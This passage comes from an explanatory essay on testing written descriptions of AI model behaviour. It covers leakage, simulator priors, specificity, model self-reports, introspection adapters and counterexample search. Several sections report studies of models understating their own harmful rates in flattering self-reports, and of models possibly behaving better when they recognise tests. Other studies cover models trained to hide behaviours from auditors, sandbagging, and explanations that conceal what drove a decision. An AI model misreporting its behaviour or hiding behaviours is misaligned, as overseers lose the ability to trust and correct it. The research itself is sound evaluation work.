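To correct for this, they trained T5-Base, a small language model, as the simulator and had it predict every output three times: from the question and the explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the third prediction was right, the explanation counted as leaking. They then calculated the gain over the question alone separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and took the plain average:

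LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

The adjustment changed the results considerably. The first two columns of results are for SNLI, a test of how one sentence relates to another, and the last two are for common-sense questions. LAS is in percentage points.

| Who wrote the explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | Common-sense accuracy | Common-sense LAS |
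|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that explained its chosen answer | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| A model that explained without conditioning on its answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |

On the common-sense questions, the model that explained its chosen answer made itself more predictable than people did, but once Hase and colleagues adjusted for leaks, its explanations had no detectable benefit. The model in the last row has 93.7% accuracy on SNLI but a LAS of −15.8. This is possible because LAS gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, however many there are of each. Suppose 97 explanations in 100 leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other three lower it by 40. The overall gain is 8.5 points, but LAS is −15. Hase and colleagues attribute the low scores of the model in the last row to non-leaking explanations that misled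 the simulator.

One weakness of the adjustment is that it counts an explanation as non-leaking whenever the simulator gets the answer wrong from the explanation alone, even if the explanation strongly suggests a wrong answer. The non-leaking group therefore collects the most misleading explanations, which tends to lower its gain. The simulator was also small by current standards. When three of the researchers took its place on 600 examples, their judgements of leakage agreed with the simulator's reasonably well (a correlation of 0.53), but their scores for individual explanations agreed much less (0.29).

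Hase and colleagues also had crowd workers rate explanations from 1 to 5, and found no clear relation between the ratings and how much an explanation improved prediction. The best predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone, although the differences were small (3.21 against 3.02 on SNLI, for example). If readers like explanations that give away the answer, choosing explanations by their ratings will favour those that do.

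A behaviour description can't leak in quite this way, because it has to cover held-out inputs that the writer never saw. But an attempt to eliminate the simulator prior showed that it can still leak something else.

### Scores from class names alone

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues measured how well a simulator could predict using its prior alone. They took existing text classifiers for six datasets, including film reviews, news stories and short biographies. The biography classifier, for example, decides whether someone is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. Language models had to predict the classifiers' outputs on 50 randomly drawn sets of 20 texts, one text at a time.

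The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the other half. A simulator that always gave the true label, and knew nothing about the classifier, would therefore score 0.5. But simulators that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if such a simulator matched every correct output, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since

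0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

Presumably many of these texts are ambiguous and mislead the simulator and the classifier in the same way. For example, both might mistake a surgeon's biography for a physician's if it mostly describes routine consultations. A simulator can therefore predict the errors of a model it has never seen, and a tester without this baseline would credit the explanation for those predictions.

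Poché and colleagues then added three kinds of explanation. Concepts are groups of words meant to show what the classifier has learned about each class. Attributions, computed with LIME, show how much each word in an example contributed to the output. Rationales are justifications written by a small language model. With their main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, concepts and attributions raised scores by more than chance would explain, but the gains were small compared with how much scores varied between datasets and draws.

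The quality of the explanations made surprisingly little difference to the simulator's score. Its average on dentists, physicians and surgeons was 0.712 with either of two methods, though most people would find one method's concept for "dentist" far more informative. That concept consisted of words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the other method offered only words that count against the class, such as "Professor" and "Faculty".

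This result may mean that the explanations added little to the information the simulators already had, or that the simulators didn't use helpful information because classifying the texts themselves was easier. Poché and colleagues favour the second reading, which they call the shortcut hypothesis. It fits their finding that explanations helped most where direct classification was hard, as with telling anger from annoyance. On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the true label almost every time, whatever other information they were given, so explanations can hardly have helped them find the classifier's mistakes. This evidence doesn't prove that the simulators failed to use the explanations. The simulators were also fairly small models (up to 15 billion parameters) working on familiar tasks without step-by-step reasoning, and a stronger simulator might make more use of the explanations.

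An obvious remedy is to hide the class names. If the classes are "Class_0" and "Class_1", a simulator can't answer just by classifying the text itself, because it isn't told which label means "surgeon" and has to infer that from the examples and explanations. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had introduced this remedy, and Poché and colleagues tested it with an explanation that only matched each label to a concept, such as Class_0 to "surgeon" and Class_1 to "dentist". The explanation deliberately left out when the classifier chooses each class and where it goes wrong, yet it scored higher than every real concept method they tried.

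The same result could occur in the pharmacy example. Suppose a tester renames refusals and answers "response A" and "response B". A reader with no description then has to guess which label means refusal. They have an even chance of scoring 94% with the labels right or 6% with them reversed, so they score 50% on average.

| Description with hidden names | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | |
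| "It gives response A to questions about medicine doses" | 90% | +40 points |
| "Response A means that it declines" | 94% | +44 points |
| "It gives response A to every message that mentions a child" | 100% | +50 points |

The analyst's sentence, which lowered accuracy by 4 points when the reader knew the names, now seems to raise it by 40. Nearly all of that gain comes from the reader working out what A means. The description in the third row contains nothing about this assistant's behaviour, yet it leads to higher accuracy than the analyst's sentence. Deleting words like "declines" from descriptions wouldn't prevent the leak, because a mention of medicine doses is clue enough. Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation like theirs whenever testers hide the names, so that a real description gets credit only for what it adds. They also recommend using tasks that the simulator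 can't already do.

### What the describer already assumed

Describers also have a prior, which is what a person or language model would write about a model without having seen what it does. A language model asked to describe a typical pharmacy's chat assistant would probably mention that it declines questions about doses. If it writes the same sentence after reading the assistant's records, the records did not affect that part of the description. The sentence might be right, but the describer's writing it is no evidence that it is.

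The most thorough tests of this have been done on methods that describe a model's internal activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied verbalisers, which are language models that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. Earlier researchers had tested verbalisers on six kinds of fact. For example, the target model might process a text about the United States, and the verbaliser would have to name the country's currency from the activations. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which they gave the same language model the original text instead of the activations.

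| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, a verbaliser trained for the task | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, an untrained verbaliser | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Original text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A verbaliser that can detect from the activations that the text was about the United States can supply "dollar" from its own training. The test therefore can't show whether the verbaliser extracted any of the target model's knowledge.

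Li and colleagues separated the two by training the target on facts that the verbaliser lacked. The facts came from biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the person's name. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used fantasy names and attributes. LIT, one of the verbalisers, named the right country for 72% of people in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third. With the shuffled facts, verbalisers' answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

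In a further experiment, the researchers trained the verbaliser itself on fantasy people. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT was right about 24% of the time when the target had learned the same facts and 27% when it hadn't. If the answers had come from the target's activations, the second figure should have been about what guessing would give (each attribute had at most ten possible values). The models were small and the questions simple, so larger verbalisers may do better, but a tester would need the same control to find out.

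The control also works for black boxes. A tester could build a pharmacy assistant with an unexpected rule, such as declining messages about sun cream, and check whether the describer finds that rule or reports the usual one about doses. Shuffling the responses among the existing records takes less work. If the describer writes the same sentence from the shuffled records, it isn't using the records.

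### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, have a built-in check but may still need such controls. One language model turns an activation into a few lines of English, and another turns the English back into an activation. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the score.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a high reconstruction score shows only that the text picks out the right activation. They imagine a description containing two claims, first that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second could be false and would affect the score only to the extent that its wording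 changed the reconstruction.

The describer's prior comes from its training. Both language models first learned from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. These summaries stood in for what the target model might be thinking. The descriptions were therefore fluent and plausible before the reconstruction score influenced them, and a penalty then kept the describer's writing close to that starting point.

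Šekrst and Geld also cite a test by the method's developers, who deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on a related subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this second result as a sign that the score depends on how close a claim is to the subject, not on whether it is true. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

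The developers don't treat the score as proof. They backed up their main findings with other methods, such as altering the activation and watching the output, and they advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want the tool, such as for models with hidden objectives. Their argument is conceptual, with no new measurements, so it doesn't establish how often a false claim goes undetected.

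Their proposals also suit behaviour descriptions. Authors would separate the part of a description that identifies something from the part that makes a claim about it, and test a sample of those claims in a way that could prove them wrong. Checks would be stricter where mistakes would do more harm. For example, in "a cautious assistant for pharmacy customers, which declines questions about medicine doses", only the final clause makes a clear prediction, so only that clause should get credit from a prediction test.

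### A protocol for testing a description

A tester with query access to a model could combine these controls as follows.

1. Choose simulators that resemble the likely readers, and record everything they will know besides the description, such as the fact that the assistant belongs to a pharmacy.
2. Draw a random sample of held-out inputs and collect the simulators' predictions without a description. People remember their earlier predictions, so each condition needs its own group of people. A language model can start afresh each time.
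3. Build a second test set in which about half the inputs are ones where the model departed from those predictions. Then collect new predictions without a description for this set. Simulators are partly random, so some of their first mistakes would disappear on a second attempt anyway, and the description would get the credit.
4. Run both sets again with the real description, a shuffled one, a description of a similar model, and the raw records that the describer used. If the class names are hidden, add a description that gives away only the names.
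5. Ask the describer for a description without any records, and another from shuffled records, and test those too.
6. Publish the accuracy for every condition, set and simulator, with margins of error and the number of mistakes that the description removed and added.

The second test set matters because a random sample contains few informative inputs. In the pharmacy case, the reader without a description is wrong only about the 60 messages that mention a child but not a dose. The last column below shows the expected accuracy when half the test messages come from those 60 and half from the other 940.

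| What the reader gets | Ordinary messages | Half the messages defy expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 50% |
| "It declines questions about medicine doses" | 90% | 48% |
| "It declines most messages about children" | 99% | 92% |
| "It declines every message that mentions a child" | 100% | 100% |

Scores with the correct rule and with no description differ by only 6 points on ordinary messages, which a small test could easily miss. On the second set, they differ by 50 points.

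The second set also understates the harm done by the analyst's sentence. The sentence lowers this reader's score by 4 points on ordinary messages but by only about 2 on the second set, because all the mistakes it adds are on adults' dose questions, which make up a smaller share of that set. Managers would wrongly believe that the assistant gives no advice in response to those questions, so they also need the results from ordinary messages.

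## Descriptions that would fit any model

The psychologist Bertram Forer gave a personality test to his introductory psychology class, which had 39 students according to a psychology blog at Colby College. A week later, he gave every student the same personality description, as if it were their own result, and asked them to rate its accuracy from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The description came largely from an astrology book sold at newsstands. The average rating was 4.3, as Dickson and Kelly report in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (1985). Nobody gave less than 2, and only five students gave less than 4.

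The description may have been accurate, since statements like these are true of most people, but the students were wrong to think it was about them in particular. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) names two faults in personality descriptions. Some are too general to correspond to any definite behaviour, and others have "universal validity", meaning that they apply to everyone. Forer's example is that all vertebrates have two eyes, so mentioning an animal's two eyes doesn't distinguish it from any other vertebrate.

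Unlike "The assistant is usually cautious", which is too general to test, "The assistant answers questions about opening hours" makes a definite prediction about the pharmacy assistant, and the prediction is always right. But it would be just as accurate for almost any other pharmacy's assistant.

### Specificity

Specificity is how well a description tells one model from others. A simple way to measure it is to test the description on other models too:

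specificity = fidelity to the described model − average fidelity to the other models

Suppose a second pharmacy has an assistant that declines all questions about doses and answers everything else. On the same 1,000 messages, three descriptions of the first pharmacy's assistant would score as follows.

| Description | Fidelity to the pharmacy's assistant | Fidelity to the rival's assistant | Specificity |
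|---|---|---|---|
| "It never declines" | 90% | 92% | −2 points |
| "It declines questions about medicine doses" | 90% | 100% | −10 points |
| "It declines every message that mentions a child" | 100% | 90% | +10 points |

The analyst's sentence perfectly describes a different assistant from the one it was meant to describe. Someone who checked it only against the first pharmacy's records would see 90% agreement and have no reason to suspect the mistake.

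The result depends on which models the tester chooses for comparison. Almost any true sentence about a pharmacy chatbot distinguishes it from a model that writes poetry, so the useful comparison is with models that readers might confuse with it or choose instead.

A description that fits every model can still be useful. Someone who has never used a chatbot learns something from "It sometimes gives wrong answers", although this is true of all chatbots. But such a description can't help a pharmacy choose between two assistants or tell whether last week's update changed anything.

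### Matching report cards to models

In 2024, Yang and colleagues used a matching test to measure how specific their report cards were. A language model received three questions, two models' answers to them and the two models' cards, and had to match each card to the right set of answers. Random guessing would be right half the time. The test used nine models and 8,640 matches per topic.

Yang and colleagues compared the cards with two substitutes: a few raw examples of each model's earlier answers, usually four, and a constant guess made without any description. The constant guess assigned the better set of answers to the model with the higher score on the whole topic, and chose at random if the two sets were equally good.

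| Topic | Report cards | Raw examples | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High-school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High-school chemistry | 71% | 59% | 70% |
| High-school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| High-school world history | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Machine learning | 66% | 63% | 65% |
| College mathematics | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| Agreeing to become less helpful, harmless and honest | 74% | 90% | 56% |
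| Preferring short-term rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Correcting Chinese grammar | 78% | 82% | not available |

On the seven exam topics, the cards beat the constant guess by only 0 to 3 points. Each card listed specific strengths and weaknesses, but someone who knew only which model was stronger could have matched the answers almost as well.

The test is a little unfair to the cards. The constant guess used the marked results of each quiz, while the guesser had to judge for itself which answers were right. Three questions also provide little information. If one model gets 80% of questions right and another gets 60%, the constant guess is right about 70% of the time. A card that correctly describes a weakness in probability improves on this only when a probability question comes up.

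On the two topics about risky tendencies, raw examples did much better than the cards. Models have habits of phrasing, such as "As an AI language model", and a guesser can match these without learning anything about the model's tendencies. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the models' reasoning from the quiz answers and left only the final choice. For the exam topics, they had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the answers. The raw examples then lost much of their advantage, and the cards gave the highest accuracy. (Cutting an answer down to "(A)" also removes nearly everything that a raw example could match, so this version of the test probably favours the cards.)

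A description can therefore be specific to one model and still be inaccurate about things that matter. Yang and colleagues point out that a card could identify a model by its verbal habits and be wrong about its mathematical ability. To test for this separately, they had a language model rank the models using only their cards, then compared the result with a ranking based on the models' answers. The cards predicted the answer-based ranking better than raw examples or the models' general popularity with users did.

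The guesser's ability also affects the score. In a smaller test on four exam topics, Llama-3.1-405B matched 70% to 84% of the cards correctly. The much smaller Llama-3-8B, given cards for the same models, matched 43% to 49%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Eighteen volunteers gave the cards 230 sets of ratings, which averaged above 4 out of 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. Each volunteer saw a question, a model's answer and a relevant excerpt from that model's card. They were in much the same position as Forer's students, who rated one description with nothing to compare it to. If some volunteers had unknowingly received an excerpt from a different model's card, the difference in ratings would have shown how much the approval depended on the card describing the right model.

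### Models that describe themselves

The easiest way to get a description of a chat model is to ask the model for one. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether such descriptions are specific to the model that gives them. The study covered six small to mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each leading model was tested with reasoning on and off, making twelve entries in total.

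They measured the models' behaviour on nine evaluations. Six covered demographic bias in decisions such as loans, accuracy on exam questions, giving up a right answer when a user objects, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misusing tools under pressure, and lying under pressure. In two more, the model acted as an airline's customer service agent. One measured how often it broke the airline's rules, and the other how often it passed the customer to a human. The last used scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die.

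Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions. In the test of giving up right answers, for example, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model gives up a right answer in each subject. Blandfort and Pawar obtained a predicted rate for every condition and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that they did not track them. If the predicted rate was the same for every condition, they counted the correlation as 0.

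| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| **Given a description of the situation** | |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| **Given the model's measured rates on other conditions** | |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked about the model | 0.28 |
| **Given the exact test questions** | |
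| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves | 0.35 |
| **Without asking any model** | |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Llama 3.3 70B shows how a self-report can fail. When researchers asked how often it would give up a right answer under pressure, it predicted 0% for every subject, and it predicted the same for "a capable AI assistant". When the prompt included the exact questions, its predictions for itself had a correlation of 0.20 with its real rates. The other models' average behaviour had a correlation of 0.37 with those rates, although that average included no data from Llama.

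Models made better predictions when they had more information, but not when the question was about themselves. The result was 0.24 when they were asked about "you" and 0.28 when they were asked about "AI agents in general". This difference could be chance, so there was no evidence that models draw on special knowledge of themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 also made better predictions from a model's record than the model itself did.

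Other models' self-predictions did better still, at 0.35, but this comparison is uneven because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. In a fairer test, Blandfort and Pawar compared each individual model's predictions about itself with every model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so a model's description of itself fit other models almost as well.

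#### How much there was to know

Self-descriptions can be specific only if models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the variation in a model's rates that is particular to that model as

1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured rates. On exam accuracy, r averages 0.83. If c were 0.85, the share would be 1 − (0.83 ÷ 0.85)², or about 5%. Models do badly in the same subjects, so a model's description of its own weak subjects will also fit other models.

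The estimated share was about 4% for exam accuracy and 10% for choosing wrong answers that earn more points. It was largest, up to about 97%, for demographic bias and the two airline evaluations. Self-reports could have captured a lot about each model there, but they were still inaccurate. For breaking the airline's rules, the correlation with real rates was 0.01 for self-reports and 0.11 for predictions from the exact tasks. These two correlations are weak evidence, because each model had only seven conditions and the exact tasks showed only how a conversation began.

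Models' predictions about themselves weren't entirely generic. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, predictions made from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's own rates, more than chance would explain. Some of this correlation could come from a model picking up details in the questions that the average doesn't reflect, which wouldn't require self-knowledge.

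Another result makes the low scores harder to interpret. The researchers also had a language model write new scenarios similar to those in the evaluations, and measured how each model behaved in them. The results correlated at only 0.14 with the original rates, so either the new scenarios were poor imitations or the rates depend heavily on the details of each question. In the second case, a model asked in general terms how it behaves has no stable tendency to report. That would explain the 0.04, but not why models that could see the exact test questions did no better than answers about AI agents in general.

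#### A flattering bias

Models did predict better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they were shown the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating. However, they had predicted in advance that models would understate harmful rates, and the models did so by 19 points on average and by 42 points for tool misuse.

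An auditor therefore learns very little from a statement such as "I wouldn't do that". Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking how a capable AI agent would behave, because the answers are at least as accurate and less flattering. They also got better results by asking models which of two situations was more likely to lead to a behaviour. This produced a correlation of 0.22 from a description alone, perhaps because a model can choose a situation without admitting to the behaviour.

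The leading models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models' on the four evaluations where a comparison was possible, though the margin of error was wide enough to hide a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, but this didn't solve the problem either. The models learned to predict what they had been trained to predict, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

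The study was also limited because some leading models never misbehaved on certain evaluations, which left nothing to predict. They may have recognised the tests, all of which are public, and behaved better than they would in use. It is also hard to distinguish a model that can't describe its own behaviour accurately from one that can but misreports it.

### Explanations of single decisions

Mayne and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in the same year. Their test also measures self-knowledge by prediction, but starts from a single decision. For example, a model reads a short profile of a patient, including age, blood pressure and type of chest pain, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A simulator then predicts the model's decision about another patient who differs in one or two features. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets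 on health, income, business and moral dilemmas.

The explanations helped for all 18 models. They removed a net 11.0% to 36.5% of the simulators' mistakes, a measure called normalised gain, and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Gains varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Some of this gain could come from general facts about heart disease, which would help predict any competent model's decisions. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had made the same decision.

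| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

The differences don't always match the other columns because of rounding. Models' own explanations were better in every family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. Some of the advantage could come from the reasoning that a model generates before it answers, but the Gemma 3 models generate none and their own explanations were still better.

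The advantage is small, however, because another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what made the explanations useful would therefore have been just as true of a different model that made the same decision. The remainder doesn't have to come from introspection. A model that generally gives unusual weight to age may mention age when it explains a decision. The same tendency would influence both the explanation and the next decision, so the explanation would predict that decision even if the model had not observed its own reasoning.

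About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five simulators. For instance, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again sparing the women. Any model that had chosen to continue could have given the same explanation, which hid the effect of gender on GPT-5.2's choice.

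### Why the results differ

The two studies' findings are more alike than their conclusions. Both found that most of the useful content in models' statements about themselves was common to other models, and that at most a small part was specific to the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar emphasise how small this specific part is, while Mayne and colleagues emphasise that it exists. Their main figures can't be compared, because 0.04 is a correlation with behaviour and 36.5% is a share of mistakes removed.

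The most important remaining difference between the studies is what the models had to do. Mayne and colleagues had a model explain a decision it had just made, and a simulator then applied the explanation to a nearly identical case. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast how often they would do something across many cases. They suggest that the information behind a single decision is present in the computation that produces it, while a rate isn't present in any single computation. A model would have to estimate its rate by imagining many cases, much as an outsider would. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

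The subject matter differed too. Training gives a model many incentives to deny that it lies or misuses tools, but a model has no obvious incentive to hide how it judges blood pressure. Mayne and colleagues found their smallest gains on moral dilemmas, which fits this account. They warn that explanations might be less reliable when a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons.

The studies also used different baselines. Blandfort and Pawar compared self-reports with other models' actual behaviour on the same questions, which was the best predictor they had. Mayne and colleagues gave their simulators the model's first decision but not other models' judgements of the second patient. If most models diagnose a patient the same way, a simulator given those judgements might have predicted the model's second decision without an explanation.

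A single experiment could separate these possibilities by using the same models and behaviours for both kinds of prediction. In the test of giving up right answers, for instance, a model could explain why it gave up its right answer to one question. Simulators would then predict its response to a similar question and how often it gives up right answers across the whole subject. For each prediction, some simulators would get the model's own explanation and others one from a different model that had also given up a right answer. Half of each group would also see how other models had responded to the questions covered by the prediction. The same design could be run on medical profiles, where there is nothing to hide.

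| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Own explanations help more with single responses but not with rates | Models know something about their decisions but can't turn it into a forecast |
| The advantage disappears when simulators see other models' responses | The explanations contained little that was specific to the model |
| The advantage appears on medical profiles but not on giving up right answers | Models misreport behaviour that makes them look bad |

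Testers should include plenty of questions on which the models behave differently. When all the models behave alike, a specific description and a generic one lead to the same predictions, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

### Training models to report what they learned

Training might teach models to give specific accounts of themselves if they don't do so by default. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built several hundred versions of a language model and gave each one a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that could be attached to any version. The training rewarded each version for correctly describing its own behaviour. Because the same adapter had to produce a different description from each version, it couldn't succeed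 by teaching one standard answer.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had trained not to disclose their hidden behaviours. In each investigation, an AI agent used one auditing tool to examine a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once.

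With ten guesses, generic answers can score well. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, each in four models, so an agent that listed the same ten behaviours every time would name the right one for about 71% of the models. The agent didn't have the list of behaviours, and all the tools were scored the same way, so the adapter's lead is still informative. But this kind of score can't show that a description is specific to a model unless wrong guesses lower it.

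Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that models with the adapter often claim behaviours that appear in the training set but that the models don't have. In one test, they looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. Two models that sandbagged described some form of it in 33.0% of their responses, but models with other hidden behaviours also described it in 15.8% of theirs.

The adapter also did worse on behaviours that were present before its training began. Models reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses when the researchers added them after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already part of the model on which they trained it. Those rates are still better than the 0% without an adapter, but the drop suggests that the method may work poorly for getting an ordinary assistant to describe its long-standing habits.

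In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a separate adapter for each model they examine. They measure how the model's internal activations on its own training data differ from those on neutral text. They then train the adapter to reproduce this difference while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also keeps the model describing the behaviour in ordinary English, because a model that has learned to switch into French might otherwise answer in French.

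They compared the two methods on seven models with hidden behaviours and one without, asking each model 100 questions, five times each. A question counted as a success if at least one of the five responses described the right behaviour.

| | Adapter from Shenoy and colleagues | Adapter trained for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 39% | 66% |
| Success on a model that inserts French phrases | 100% | lower |
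| Success on a model that switches to French | 0% | higher |
| Responses that claimed an invented behaviour | 59% | 29% |

The shared adapter succeeded completely on one French behaviour and failed completely on another that was very similar. When it failed, at least 99% of the models' responses on switching to French described some distinctive behaviour that the models didn't have, rather than something bland. An auditor could easily mistake such a specific claim for a discovery, even though it fits a different model. The separate adapters produced about half as many invented behaviours by the grading language model's count. Other raters put the improvement at a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

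Kutsyk and Zieliński also counted "ordinary chatbot claims", such as "my knowledge has a cutoff date". Such claims fit almost any chatbot, and the researchers treat them as harmless but uninformative. The model without a hidden behaviour shows how they can be mistaken for success. Its training had only encouraged thorough answers, and it described itself as thorough on 55% of the questions even without an adapter, as many assistants probably would.

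Their best evidence that the reports are specific comes from a model at different stages of learning to switch into French, because the reports changed as its behaviour did. When the model had barely learned the behaviour, at most 8% of questions led to a correct report. Once it switched reliably, more than half did. All the adapters used the same training data, so the reports can't have been mere summaries of that data.

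Someone who can only send messages to a model cannot use either method, because both require adding weights to the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method also requires the data used to train it. In these experiments, researchers had deliberately added unusual behaviours, so a correct report was easy to recognise. A report about an ordinary assistant is much harder to check, because nobody has a list of the assistant's real tendencies.

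## Searching for counterexamples to a description

A description can improve people's predictions and fit one model better than its rivals, and still be wrong about inputs nobody has tried. An input is a counterexample if the model doesn't do what the description predicts. Testers can wait for counterexamples to turn up in a random sample or search for them deliberately.

### What random tests can rule out

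Suppose a tester compares a description with a model on n random inputs and finds no disagreement. If the description is wrong about a share p of all inputs, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a description survives n independent tests without a disagreement, the 95% upper bound on its disagreement rate is about 3/n, or about 1% after 300 tests. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether answers agree with their source documents, reports a human review of 25 apparent false alarms by the judges. None was a genuine false alarm, but with only 25 cases the upper bound on the share that are genuine is still about 12%.

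An upper bound of 1% still allows many errors. Suppose the pharmacy now uses the description "It declines every message that mentions a child", but the assistant also declines messages about childproof caps, which make up one message in 10,000. If a million customers write in, about 100 will get a refusal the pharmacy didn't expect.

| Random tests, no disagreement found | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance that the tests would include a question about caps |
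|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

A tester who thought of trying other words that contain "child" could find the exception with one message.

A random sample is enough to find a counterexample to the analyst's original sentence, "It declines questions about medicine doses". The sentence is wrong about 10% of the pharmacy's messages, so 30 random ones would include at least one counterexample about 96% of the time. Deliberate search becomes more important as a description improves, because the remaining exceptions are rarer.

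### The search, step by step

The tester first turns the description into predictions, as in an ordinary fidelity test, and then chooses some messages that should trigger the behaviour (a refusal, for example) according to the description, and some that shouldn't. The first group can expose false alarms, where the description predicts a refusal that doesn't happen, and the second can expose misses, where the model refuses although the description predicts it won't.

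| Message | Why the tester sends it | Prediction from the analyst's sentence | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen can I take? | It asks about a dose, so it should trigger a refusal | declines | answers |
| Which sun cream suits a child? | It doesn't ask about a dose, so it shouldn't | answers | declines |
| How much ibuprofen can I give my mother? | It changes only the patient in a message that the assistant declined | declines | answers |
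| Which toothbrush can I give my child? | It changes only the product question in the same message | answers | declines |

The adult's dose question and the sun cream question both refute the sentence, since the model answered the first and declined the second. The other two messages help to explain why it fails. In the analyst's records, the child and the dose always appeared together. Changing one feature at a time separates them and shows that the refusals depend on the child. The tester can revise the description to "It declines every message that mentions a child".

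The next messages should be close to the boundary of the new description, such as questions about "my 15-year-old", a first-aid kit for a school, or a childproof cap. Some of these will show that the description's wording is unclear before they show anything about the assistant.

Chat models respond partly at random, so the tester should send each of these messages several times. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an automated testing tool, ran 50 test scenarios five times each. Scores were steady for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, but varied widely between runs for scenarios in between. A single reply near a boundary may therefore be a fluke, whether or not it was expected.

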